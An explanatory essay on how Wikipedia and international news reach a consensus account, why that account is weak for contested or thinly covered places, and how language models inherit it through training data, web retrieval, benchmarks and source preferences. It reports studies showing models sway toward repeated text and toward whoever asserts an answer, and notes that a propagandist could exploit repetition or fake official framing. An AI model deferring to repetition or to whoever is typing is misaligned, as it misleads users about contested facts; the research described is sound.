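# Wikipedia and international news as an AI model's default source on contested places

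## How Wikipedia and the press arrive at an agreed account

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written by volunteers, and anyone may edit it. It has more than three hundred language editions, each written independently by its own volunteers. Its articles are based on published sources, which for recent events are largely news reports. A few international agencies, including Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, supply much of the foreign news that other outlets print. For someone far from a place, Wikipedia and agency reports are often most of what is easy to find about it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge collections of text that include both.

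The *reference-work consensus* is the account that encyclopedias, above all Wikipedia, and the large international news organisations agree on. A *contested region* is a place whose status, history or recent events people dispute, or one with too little documentation for the published record to settle them. Kashmir is one, because India and Pakistan both claim it. A rural district that no newspaper covers is another, even though there is no published disagreement about it, because nothing about it has been published. *Local testimony* is what people who live in a place, or who saw an event there, report about it, whether or not anyone has published it.

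The consensus account is a model's default if the model gives it as the answer unless something specific counts against it. For example, when a user asks how many people died in a battle, the model gives Wikipedia's figure without checking how the editors arrived at it. This is often sensible, but whether the model should depart from the default in a particular case depends a good deal on how the agreement came about.

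### One figure, twenty outlets

In a hypothetical case, a news agency, quoting an army, reports that 12 people died in a village. Twenty outlets reprint the figure and Wikipedia adopts it. Three residents say that about 40 died, but no news organisation has carried their account.

Newspapers subscribe to agencies largely so that they don't have to send their own reporters. When twenty outlets run an agency's story about a village, and the agency got its information from the army, none of the twenty knows more than the army told the agency. These are *dependent reports*. They share an origin, so their agreement adds little evidence.

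Under Wikipedia's guideline on sources, a wire story counts as one source however many papers carry it. Editors should also watch for circular sourcing, since journalists sometimes take their facts from Wikipedia. The verifiability policy rules out citing Wikipedia itself or any site that copies it. Since March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), editors of the English edition may not use language models to create or substantially rewrite articles. In principle, this prevents material that models took from Wikipedia from returning to it as new text.

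An editor who applied all this to the village would find that the only source for the figure of 12 is repeating an army's statement, and that the residents' figure has no source. The article would still give 12, perhaps with the words "according to the army".

### What editors may write

Suppose an editor has spoken to the residents and wants to add their number. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check any statement against a published source, and the editor who adds the statement must supply that source. A reliable source must have published the information first, "even if you are sure something is true". An earlier wording of the policy set the threshold for inclusion at "verifiability, not truth".

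Wikipedia has good reason to require published sources, because most editors write under pseudonyms and nobody can check who they are or what they saw, whereas anybody can look up a newspaper. But the requirement excludes whatever people know and have never published. "Published" is defined broadly enough to include a document in an open archive or the inscription on a tombstone, but not what a mourner tells a visitor.

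For Wikipedia to count a published source as *reliable*, the source must also have a reputation for checking facts. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest on subjects such as history and science, and editors also accept textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers. They largely reject personal blogs, forum posts and social media. A person's own posts can support statements about that person but not claims about third parties, so if the three residents post their count on Facebook, editors can't use it to support a claim about the army.

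A small local newspaper would have a better chance of being accepted as a source, but it would still be at a disadvantage. Wikipedia editors generally consider well-established outlets reliable for facts and less-established ones less reliable. On the English edition, they prefer English-language sources when quality and relevance are equal. They may cite a report in the village's language, but in a dispute other editors can ask for the original passage and a translation.

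Wikipedia's verifiability policy also requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims, and it lists warning signs. These include a surprising claim that mainstream outlets have not covered, and a challenged claim supported only by first-hand or self-published accounts, or by people with an apparent conflict of interest. A death toll more than three times the official one, reported by three people who may have lost neighbours, shows most of these signs. The army also has an interest in the number, but its figure is reported by a news agency with a reputation for accuracy.

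Wikipedia's no original research policy also restricts the use of firsthand accounts. A witness's account is a *primary source*, one close to the event. Editors may use such sources only with care, for plain descriptive statements, and only once a reputable publisher has released them. They may not write from personal experience, so a resident who becomes an editor still cannot report what happened in the street outside. Breaking news stories also count as primary sources. Editors should therefore replace the agency's first dispatch with later, more considered work, but nobody produces such work about a village that no reporter revisits.

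Editors also may not combine published facts to reach a conclusion that no source has drawn. One example in the policy is a sentence that pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with a count of 160 wars since its founding. Each half may be well sourced, but together they imply that the UN has failed, which none of the sources states. In the village, an editor might cite forty tombstones for forty names and dates. But comparing them with the agency report to conclude that the army undercounted would be original research unless a historian or journalist had already published that conclusion.

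Finally, *neutral point of view* is the rule that articles represent published views fairly, in proportion to their weight in reliable sources. Editors call that proportion *due weight*, and they measure it by how common a view is in those sources, not by how many people hold it. Everyone in the village may believe that 40 people died, but that belief has no due weight until a reliable source publishes it. If a respected regional paper did, the article could attribute each figure to whoever gave it, though if twenty outlets gave the smaller figure, the larger one might get only a subordinate clause. In a remark that editors quote in the no original research policy, Wales said that a view held by a very small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not", except perhaps in some side article.

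When English-language sources widely use one name for a disputed place, Wikipedia editors may adopt it even though some people regard it as biased.

### How a sentence stays in

Editors can add a sentence to an article if it has a source, but whether it stays depends on the other editors. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit has presumed consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. The editors then discuss the dispute on the article's talk page, and if they can't agree, they can bring in outsiders through noticeboards or a formal request for comment. Administrators, whom the editors elect, can block people for bad behaviour but do not decide what the article should say. When editors keep undoing one another's changes instead of discussing them, it is called an *edit war*.

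In principle, the quality of arguments decides these discussions, not the number of votes. In practice, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson (2023) observed in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, consensus usually means about two-thirds of the votes, cast by people who can show that they know the rules and precedents. This favours veteran editors. The data Steinsson drew on indicate that editors are disproportionately white men from the richer countries of the Global North. Discussions held outside Wikipedia, such as at a village meeting, do not count.

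When a discussion ends without agreement, the article usually keeps its earlier version, which gives an advantage to the account that settles first. The figure of 12 was in the article from the first evening, so anyone who wants to change it has to win the argument.

Under presumed consensus, a sentence that has survived for five years on a page nobody reads also has the same formal status as one that has survived that long on a page thousands of people watch, even though many potential critics have let the second one pass.

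### From balancing views to taking sides

Wikipedia's rules have had roughly the same names for most of its life, but editors have changed how they interpret them. Steinsson traced the change through 63 articles on the English edition, all on subjects that public debate has linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He read each article's opening summary at the end of each year, up to June 2020, and rated it on a five-step scale. A summary on the lowest step presents the fringe view as normal, without criticism. On the second step, it presents that view as one side of a live dispute. On the third, it gives the experts more emphasis but still includes the fringe side's rebuttal. On the fourth, it cites a scientific consensus and gives the dissenters a little space. On the highest, it states the experts' position as fact and explains what is wrong with the alternative.

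Among the 63 Wikipedia articles, every shift over time was away from the fringe view. The homeopathy article once reported what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy a pseudoscientific system of medicine.

Steinsson explains this by the departure of editors who lost disputes over the neutrality rule, which was ambiguous. Some editors read it as an instruction to describe every controversy from outside, which is close to what Sanger had intended. Others thought it allowed or obliged them to say plainly what the best sources said. In early rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, the Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that handles the worst disputes, mostly sanctioned editors sympathetic to fringe views. New guidelines on reliable sources and fringe theories also helped their opponents. Some of the losing editors fought on until administrators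 banned them, while others drifted away or adapted. Each departure made the next dispute harder for their remaining allies to win, since an outnumbered editor has to reverse more edits alone and so reaches the limits on edit-warring sooner.

Editors' ranking of sources became stricter in the same way. They argued about the reliability of particular newspapers for nearly a decade before voting in 2017 to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for statements of fact. By then many of those who had blocked such votes were gone. Editors did the same with 38 more sources over the next four years. They now rate the *New York Times* reliable and the *New York Post* unreliable, so if the *Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *Post* disagrees, the article can call it a conspiracy theory without attribution. Earlier it would have attributed one view to each paper.

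Steinsson considered other causes of the drift. Brexit and Donald Trump's election, the shocks of 2016, came years after it had begun. New recruits are also an unlikely cause, because they have to learn the rules from experienced editors. His best evidence comes from contested votes on how the neutrality rule applies to fringe subjects. Editors who had taken the more permissive side later left or edited less at a higher rate than those who had opposed them.

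Critics of Wikipedia largely agree that this change took place, but they think it was for the worse. The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026) dates its start to August 2005, when editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas, and argues that the encyclopedia now speaks for the establishment. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether the establishment is right about the subject. Homeopathy, for example, has been tested in clinical trials, and siding with the experts made the article on it more accurate.

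Disputed places are a harder case, and Steinsson did not choose his sample to test them. The process he describes, in which the losing side leaves and the winners' interpretation becomes the only one left, would work the same way if the winners were wrong. He notes that the Croatian edition had the same core rules but still lent credence to pseudohistory.

### How accurate the result is

Wikipedia's record on ordinary subjects is good. In the best-known test, published in December 2005, the journal *Nature* found that Wikipedia, then four years old and written by volunteers, was nearly as accurate as *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Experts compared 42 pairs of science articles and found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. *Britannica* called the study fatally flawed, partly because some of the texts were excerpts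 or compilations, and noted that even on *Nature*'s figures Wikipedia had about a third more mistakes. *Nature* stood by its result.

Other comparisons from those years had similar results. The historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans in 2006 and found them "surprisingly accurate" on names, dates and events, though poor at separating important details from trivial ones. The German magazine *c't* closely examined entries for 56 search terms in 2007 and found no more errors in the German Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

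This is the strongest reason to trust the consensus by default. A model that repeats Wikipedia on the boiling point of a metal or a senator's career will nearly always be right, so a user who overrides it on a hunch will usually introduce an error. The studies are old, but Wikipedia has since become more reliable on the subjects Steinsson examined.

The studies' choice of subjects matters more than their age. They covered science, American history and topics from a large European encyclopedia, all of which have many editors and many good books. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles on US politics with *Britannica*'s and found that the Wikipedia articles with fewer revisions leaned further to one side. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities, thinks that Wikipedia as a whole may be the most accurate body of information people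 have ever made, but that its short articles can be "total garbage".

### Where the default comes under strain

An article about a remote district is likely to be short. *Thin coverage* means that a place has few articles, few sources and few editors or reporters, so its articles miss the scrutiny that made the tested articles good. Sparse foreign reporting causes problems before editing begins, because if no correspondent goes to the village, the agency's first dispatch is also its last, and editors have nothing better to cite. Edit wars are a different problem. A disputed article may have plenty of sources and editors, but the text a model learns from may reflect whichever side kept editing longer.

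The remaining difficulty is that language editions can disagree, so there may be no single consensus to repeat. The editions share the principle of neutrality, but their rules for it differ. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) counts dozens of unique policies across more than two hundred editions. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, set up a working group to standardise the neutrality policies of all 342 versions, according to the University of Technology Sydney article *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025). A discussion of a proposed global standard opened on June 17, 2026. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's internal newspaper, reported that leaders of many smaller projects had told the organisers their communities lacked the time or experience to write core policies of their own.

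## How a language model comes to rely on them

A language model may learn the figure of 12 deaths from its training text, or find it on the web when someone asks about the village. Developers also test models against answers drawn from Wikipedia, which favours models that repeat what Wikipedia says. Experiments suggest that when a model's input contains both figures, its choice between them depends partly on who gave each one and how often each appears.

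### Training text

During training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it retains many of the facts in that text. It can later answer questions from what it retained, without any documents to consult, which researchers call *closed-book answering*. If the training text included the agency's dispatch, the twenty reprints and the Wikipedia article, the figure of 12 appeared in it up to 22 times and the figure of 40 never appeared. The real count would probably be lower because developers remove many duplicate pages before training, but the residents' account would still be missing.

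Wikipedia is a small part of the training text, but developers have often given it extra weight. OpenAI's collection for GPT-3, described in 2020, had about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 3 billion, or 0.6%, came from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia still made up 3% of the text used in training, because OpenAI went through it about 3.4 times but used less than half of the much larger web crawl. For its first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta took 4.5% of the training text from Wikipedia and went through it nearly two and a half times, while most of the other text appeared about once. Meta used 20 language editions, all in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, which left out the Hindi and Urdu articles on Kashmir.

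Newer training datasets are so large that Wikipedia's overall share has shrunk. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data, assembled nearly 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 in 2024. Fewer than 4 billion of them, or about 0.1%, came from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The institute raised that share to several per cent for a short final stage of training on higher-quality text.

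News articles in training data mostly come from web crawls, and developers rarely report their share separately. C4, a cleaned-up crawl that Google released and Meta also used for LLaMA, gives some idea. When the Washington Post and the Allen Institute ranked its websites by amount of text in 2023, Wikipedia came second, and the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Guardian* were in the top ten. A district newspaper with a few hundred pages online would rank very far down. The companies with the strongest models no longer publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't tell how much Wikipedia or news those models learned from.

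### Searching the web

Many assistants also search the web before they answer. In this process, called *retrieval*, software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. Retrieval could correct what a model learned in training, for example by finding a regional newspaper's later report from a contested village. How often it does so depends on which sites the assistant uses.

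Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and recorded the sources.

| | GPT-4o-mini with web search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries on which Wikipedia appeared | 49% | 28% | 81% |
| Share of citations from encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Share of citations from news outlets | 7.2% | about 2% | about 2% |
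| Share of citations from social media | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

Ordinary Google results included Wikipedia most often, but they also gave the user eight or nine other pages to compare. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, cited a median of three sources, so when Wikipedia was one of them, it was a large part of the evidence. The model almost never cited social media, where the village's residents are most likely to have posted their count.

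Wikipedia also had more influence on the answers than other cited pages. Huang and colleagues broke each answer into single facts and used an automated classifier to estimate how far each cited page supported them. Wikipedia pages scored 2.6 percentage points above the average cited page in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 5.4 points above it in Google's. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below average in Google's answers, so Google took little from them even when it cited them. Part of Wikipedia's advantage may come from the method, which scores each page by its best-matching passage and so favours long pages.

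GPT-4o-mini also used tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often when it searched than when it answered from memory. The study did not test whether searching also tends to remove phrases like "according to the army". If it does, a figure that Wikipedia attributes to one side in a conflict would reach the user as a plain fact.

The queries date from about 2018, were mostly requests for settled facts, and were sent from one location in Illinois. GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how an assistant today would handle a question about a disputed district.

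Other audits show that the mix varies between companies. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), news outlets supplied about a fifth of the citations from OpenAI's search models but about 7 to 9% of those from Perplexity's and Google's. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a study of how websites can get assistants to cite them, counted 352 citations of English Wikipedia, the second most of any site. The *New York Times* had 174, the *Guardian* 124 and the *Wall Street Journal* 122. Among sources whose country the study identified, American ones made up 86% for ChatGPT and 83% for Perplexity.

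Assistants also cite less in some languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models news questions and told them to cite any source they consulted. The models cited a source in about 94% of answers for the United States and Canada and for Turkish, but in 86% for Hindi. A citation was weak evidence that the answer was right. GPT-5 cited a source 97.8% of the time and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one 84.7% of the time and was 93.7% accurate.

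A long list of sources may also look like stronger evidence than it is. ChatGPT averaged 14.7 different sources per answer in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). When the question is about a news event, many of those sources may rely on each other or on the same original report.

Assistants also affect Wikipedia, because they answer questions that people once took to the site. Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), an AFP story, reported that the site's human traffic had fallen 8%, while visits by AI companies' software had grown. Jimmy Wales, the cofounder, called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, so a lasting fall could eventually leave more articles unchecked.

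### Wikipedia as the answer key

To measure how often a model is right, researchers need an *answer key*, a source they take as correct. Wikipedia is free, broad and usually accurate, so it is an obvious choice.

FActScore, a test that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, uses Wikipedia as its reference for factual accuracy. A model writes a person's biography, the test breaks it into short factual statements, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. If the model gives a birth year from a family's own records and Wikipedia has a different one, the score falls even if the family is right. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain mostly specific, checkable facts, and they assumed that the reference text does not contradict itself. That assumption is reasonable for an actor's filmography but would not hold for a border war that two language editions of Wikipedia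 describe differently.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, relies on Wikipedia less formally. Its question writers could use any web page as evidence, but most of the questions have a Wikipedia article among their sources. OpenAI included a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer. The grading separates wrong answers from *abstention*, in which a model says it doesn't know or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

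The double check in SimpleQA should remove most disputed questions, so a test like this seldom penalises a model for departing from Wikipedia on a contested place. Such tests probably encourage a model to rely on Wikipedia indirectly. Developers compare versions of a model partly by their scores on these tests, and the version that agrees with Wikipedia does better on thousands of undisputed questions. The same version then answers questions about the village, where agreement with Wikipedia is a much weaker sign that an answer is right.

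### Two sources with different answers

So far, the model has had no access to the residents' figure. Suppose instead that retrieval returns one document giving 12 and another giving 40. *Source preference* is a model's tendency to favor one kind of source over another when their claims are equally plausible. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured it in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

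The researchers took 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset, because with real ones a model would choose whichever source matched what it had learned in training. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each pair was two equally plausible tables, identical except for that detail.

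They also invented the sources. Newspapers had ordinary American titles with a fictional town inserted, and government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of" followed by a fictional town. Private individuals had common American names, and social media users had handles made of two random words and four digits.

Each model saw both tables and chose between answers A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first with no sources named and then with a source attached to each table. The preference for A's source is the difference:

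preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.65 when table A comes from a newspaper and table B from a private person, the preference for the newspaper is 0.15, or 15 points. Subtracting the original 0.50 removes any preference for A unrelated to the source. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position, and averaged the results over all pairs.

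All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, then newspapers, with private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private people and social media users. In the village, that order would put the army's statement first, the news agency's report second and the residents' accounts last.

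Every model also tended to side with the newspaper that had the higher circulation and the social media user who had more followers. Most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the question, which would help a district paper. A person's academic title, age and gender made little difference.

Both versions were equally plausible and the sources were unknown, so a careful reader might well decline to choose. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, and only one, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave it more than half. For most models, naming the sources did not change these probabilities much. In 11 of the models, the preferences kept the same order as before.

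### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set the source that models ranked highest, a government agency, against the lowest, social media users. Two different users each had a copy of the same table, and the agency had one table that contradicted it. All 13 models now sided with the users, and the preference moved by an average of 33.9 points.

Two further versions of the test suggest that the models switched because the table was repeated, and that the number of users supporting it had little effect. When the researchers put both users' names at the top of a single table, the models stayed with the government agency, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points. When they showed one user's table twice, with no second witness, the models again switched to the user, and the preference moved by 30.0 points.

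This is perhaps the paper's most important result for contested places. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to count a reprinted wire story once, but these models did nothing similar. In the case of the village, government, press and repetition would all favour 12.

The researchers told the models to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. They then trained one of the smallest models, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself. In some examples, the model being trained saw one of the tables twice, while the frozen copy saw each table only once. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and gave a weight of 0.8 to examples with repetition and 0.2 to examples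 without.

The retraining, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government agency conflicted with a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the agency conflicted with a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training had used only newspapers and private people, so the learning carried over to new kinds of source. Nobody has shown that the method works in larger models or on ordinary web pages, where copies differ in wording.

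The remedy also deliberately leaves the ranking of sources unchanged. A retrained model would give the twenty reprints less weight, but it would still rank the army above a resident. The researchers don't claim that this ranking is right, and they point out that marginalised individuals can be more credible than institutions.

All the material was in English and in tables, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The sources were invented, so they lacked the long record of being right or wrong that a real army may have. None of them was an encyclopedia, so the study doesn't show where Wikipedia would rank.

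### Familiar names

Models pick up the reputations of real news outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to compare pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and to say which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings of the outlets were very similar.

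In a second experiment, the researchers used real coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on each. The models chose mostly left-leaning and centrist articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted towards articles that now carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models to disregard preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

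The weight that developers give to Wikipedia or news text in training can't fully explain which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten public training collections that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match how the models ranked the outlets. Fox News had many such documents and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had few and ranked high. Counting one phrase is a narrow test, however. Two models built on the same Llama base also had markedly different preferences after different later training.

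A source's name helps it only if the model recognises that name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle. If a model can fail to recognise the Associated Press by its handle, it is unlikely to recognise a district newspaper that publishes only on Facebook.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation, from a different field, of how such a preference could arise in training. They had 12 models, several of them from 2026, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The models chose an item that met one fewer requirement than its rival 68% of the time when it came from a site the model favoured and the rival came from one it avoided. With the sites reversed, they chose the weaker item 2% of the time.

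In a separate training experiment, Song and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing the better item and arranged for one site to supply the better item more often. The model learned to favour that site's items. This shortcut was strongest where details were missing, and the models relied less on an item's source when the researchers supplied those details. If Wikipedia and the large news organisations are right most of the time, rewarding correct answers could teach a model the same shortcut, although the researchers did not test news or disputed facts.

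### A user's word against a document

A resident who talks to an assistant is another kind of source, because the claim comes from the user and not from a retrieved page. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of user and document claims on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the model saw an answer asserted by the user, one asserted by a document, both or neither. Each assertion could be right or wrong.

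They then estimated how much a correct assertion from the user, or from a document, raised the odds of a correct answer. Dividing the user's effect by the document's gives a ratio below 1 when the document has more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and averaged about 0.9 overall. It ranged from 0.43, a strong preference for documents, to 1.55, a clear preference for the user.

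Much of the preference for documents seems to come from post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The Llama models' average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it. But the wording of a claim could matter as much as its source. When Li and colleagues replaced bare statements of the answer with natural sentences that fitted the question, the average ratio rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on mathematics.

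The models were also easy to sway, whether by a user or a document. When they had the right answer, they kept it only about 41% of the time after a user asserted a wrong one, and about 31% of the time after a document gave a wrong one. When they were wrong and the user was right, they accepted the correction about 87% of the time.

Li and colleagues could make the models harder to mislead, but this also made them harder to correct. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of right and wrong assertions, it kept its correct answers 67% of the time instead of 18%, but accepted valid corrections 65% of the time instead of 92%. A model that resists a false claim about the village may therefore also resist a true one from someone with local knowledge.

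### What a resident could expect

None of these experiments had a resident contradict Wikipedia about a real place, so what follows is inference.

If the assistant answers from memory, it may well agree with a resident who tells it that 40 people died. The models that Li and colleagues tested often gave way to users, even on questions they could answer correctly, and few models would have learned much about a remote village. But the assistant would probably agree as easily with an army spokesman who told it that nobody died, because it would be deferring to whoever was typing.

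If the assistant searches first, it will probably be much less likely to accept the resident's account. The search would return several copies of the agency's report, perhaps with the Wikipedia article. These sources are documents that cite a government body, carry familiar names and repeat one another. On the evidence above, each of those features would tend to favour 12, and together they could outweigh the account of the only person in the conversation who was there. The user might see half a dozen citations and conclude that the resident was mistaken.

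A resident could make a model more likely to accept their account by giving names, dates and burial places, or by citing a local newspaper's report by its full title, all of which are reasonable to ask of any witness. But pasting in the same account three times or presenting it as an official document might also work, and a propagandist can do both. The experiments give little sign that the models could tell whether an account was well supported or just well presented.

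The newest models may do better, since most of the models in these studies are at least a generation old and many had to answer without reasoning. Developers' written rules on disputed questions may also change what a model does. But newer training alone doesn't seem to remove source preferences. Within the Qwen and Llama families that Song and colleagues tested, the newer models had stronger preferences.

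### Encyclopedias that models write

Assistants also cite propaganda sites, but an AI-written encyclopedia poses a different problem, because other models can cite what a model wrote as a reference work. The largest example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered politically biased. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes how xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles themselves.

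Grokipedia is less independent of Wikipedia than Musk's criticism suggests. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), it opened with 885,279 entries, many adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence. The adapted entries were on average 90% similar to the originals. The two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, though Grokipedia relied more on academic, government and user-generated sources and less on news. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. These were a tiny share of its citations, but English Wikipedia cited neither site.

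Other companies' models have used Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says the *Guardian* found the model citing it on the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. The model did not cite it on well-known controversies such as the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* suggests that GPT-5.2 cited it mainly on obscure subjects with few alternative sources. If that pattern is general, Grokipedia would most affect answers about remote districts, where readers are least able to catch its mistakes. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

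Grokipedia's mistakes can be large. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes looking himself up there in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). An article about a baseball player of the same name had merged the two men, and said that a minor league career led to a Pulitzer Prize. The article about Adair himself had 32 errors in 5,600 words, while Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none. Two villages with the same name, or two attacks on one village, would be just as easy to merge, and few people could notice the mistake.

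Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok, which was good at finding details on obscure websites and added context that Wikipedia lacked. This could be especially useful for a place with a three-sentence Wikipedia article, if a person checked each detail against its source.

Grokipedia's own checking has been unreliable. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found from the site's edit records that its editing system stopped around April 24, 2026. Until then, two automated accounts had made 57.8% of the edit requests in the data, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. People kept submitting corrections, including the well-documented fact that Musk's company SpaceX had gone public in June, but the site left them in a queue. Updates resumed only in late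 September.

An assistant that retrieves both encyclopedias may therefore find the same sentence about the village twice, perhaps only because Grok copied it from Wikipedia. Going by Schuster and colleagues' results, the second copy could still make a model more likely to repeat the sentence.

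## Places with few articles and few local editors

In the village case, a language model had at least one published figure to repeat. Many other places have a Wikipedia article of two or three sentences, or none, and no reporter has visited them in years. Models often answer questions about these places even though there may be no consensus among reference works to rely on.

### Where the articles are

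Wikipedia's editors can tag an article with a latitude and longitude, so researchers can map which places the encyclopedia covers. In December 2009, Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute published an early map of these *geotagged* articles, across all languages, in the *Guardian*. Antarctica had more articles than 52 of Africa's 53 countries. In 2011 the institute reported that 84% of geotagged articles were about places in Europe or North America.

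A place can have many articles and still be poorly covered. The Swahili edition had unusually many articles about places in Turkey, and Graham attributed such oddities to dedicated editors who wrote large numbers of very short articles on subjects they liked. A district could get fifty articles this way and still have no readers who would notice a mistake.

Recent data on people show a pattern similar to the one in the older maps. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts such as a person's citizenship or birthplace as short statements that software can read. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) uses Wikidata records on 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements. Of the 1.8 million birthplaces that Kronk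 could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%.

The true rural share is probably higher. Another 508,000 people had a birthplace that Kronk could not classify, often because it had no coordinates, and small villages seem the most likely places to lack them. Even if all of those birthplaces were rural, the share would rise only to about 24%. Most people in Wikidata had no birthplace listed.

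### Who writes about a place

In *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information*, Sen, Ford and colleagues (2015) studied Wikipedia articles about places in 79 language editions. For each country, they measured the share of edits to articles about places there that came from local editors, and the share of cited sources that came from local publishers.

The researchers located editors using the internet addresses behind about 5 million edits from the summer of 2014, a method that identifies the right country at least 96% of the time. They worked from totals and dropped any combination of country and edition with fewer than 20 articles to protect editors' privacy. That left 39 editions in the editor data and probably removed some of the thinnest coverage.

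Publishers were harder to locate, because a site whose address ends in .com could be based in any country. The researchers collected 31.8 million links from the articles and looked for clues about each one, including the site's registration record, the language of the page, any country ending such as .ru, and the location Wikidata listed for the organisation behind the site. A statistical model combined these clues into a probability for each country. On 198 links that the researchers had classified by hand, the model identified the right country 91% of the time, compared with 78% for a simpler rule that relied on country endings and assigned every other site to the United States. The method can't cover citations without a link, which are roughly a quarter of the total.

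The local share of sources and edits varied widely between countries. Swedish publishers supplied 93.0% of the sources in articles about Sweden, and American publishers supplied 90.6% of those in articles about the United States. People in the Netherlands made 89.2% of the edits to articles about the Netherlands. For Chad, South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, local publishers supplied less than 0.2% of the sources and local editors made less than 0.2% of the edits.

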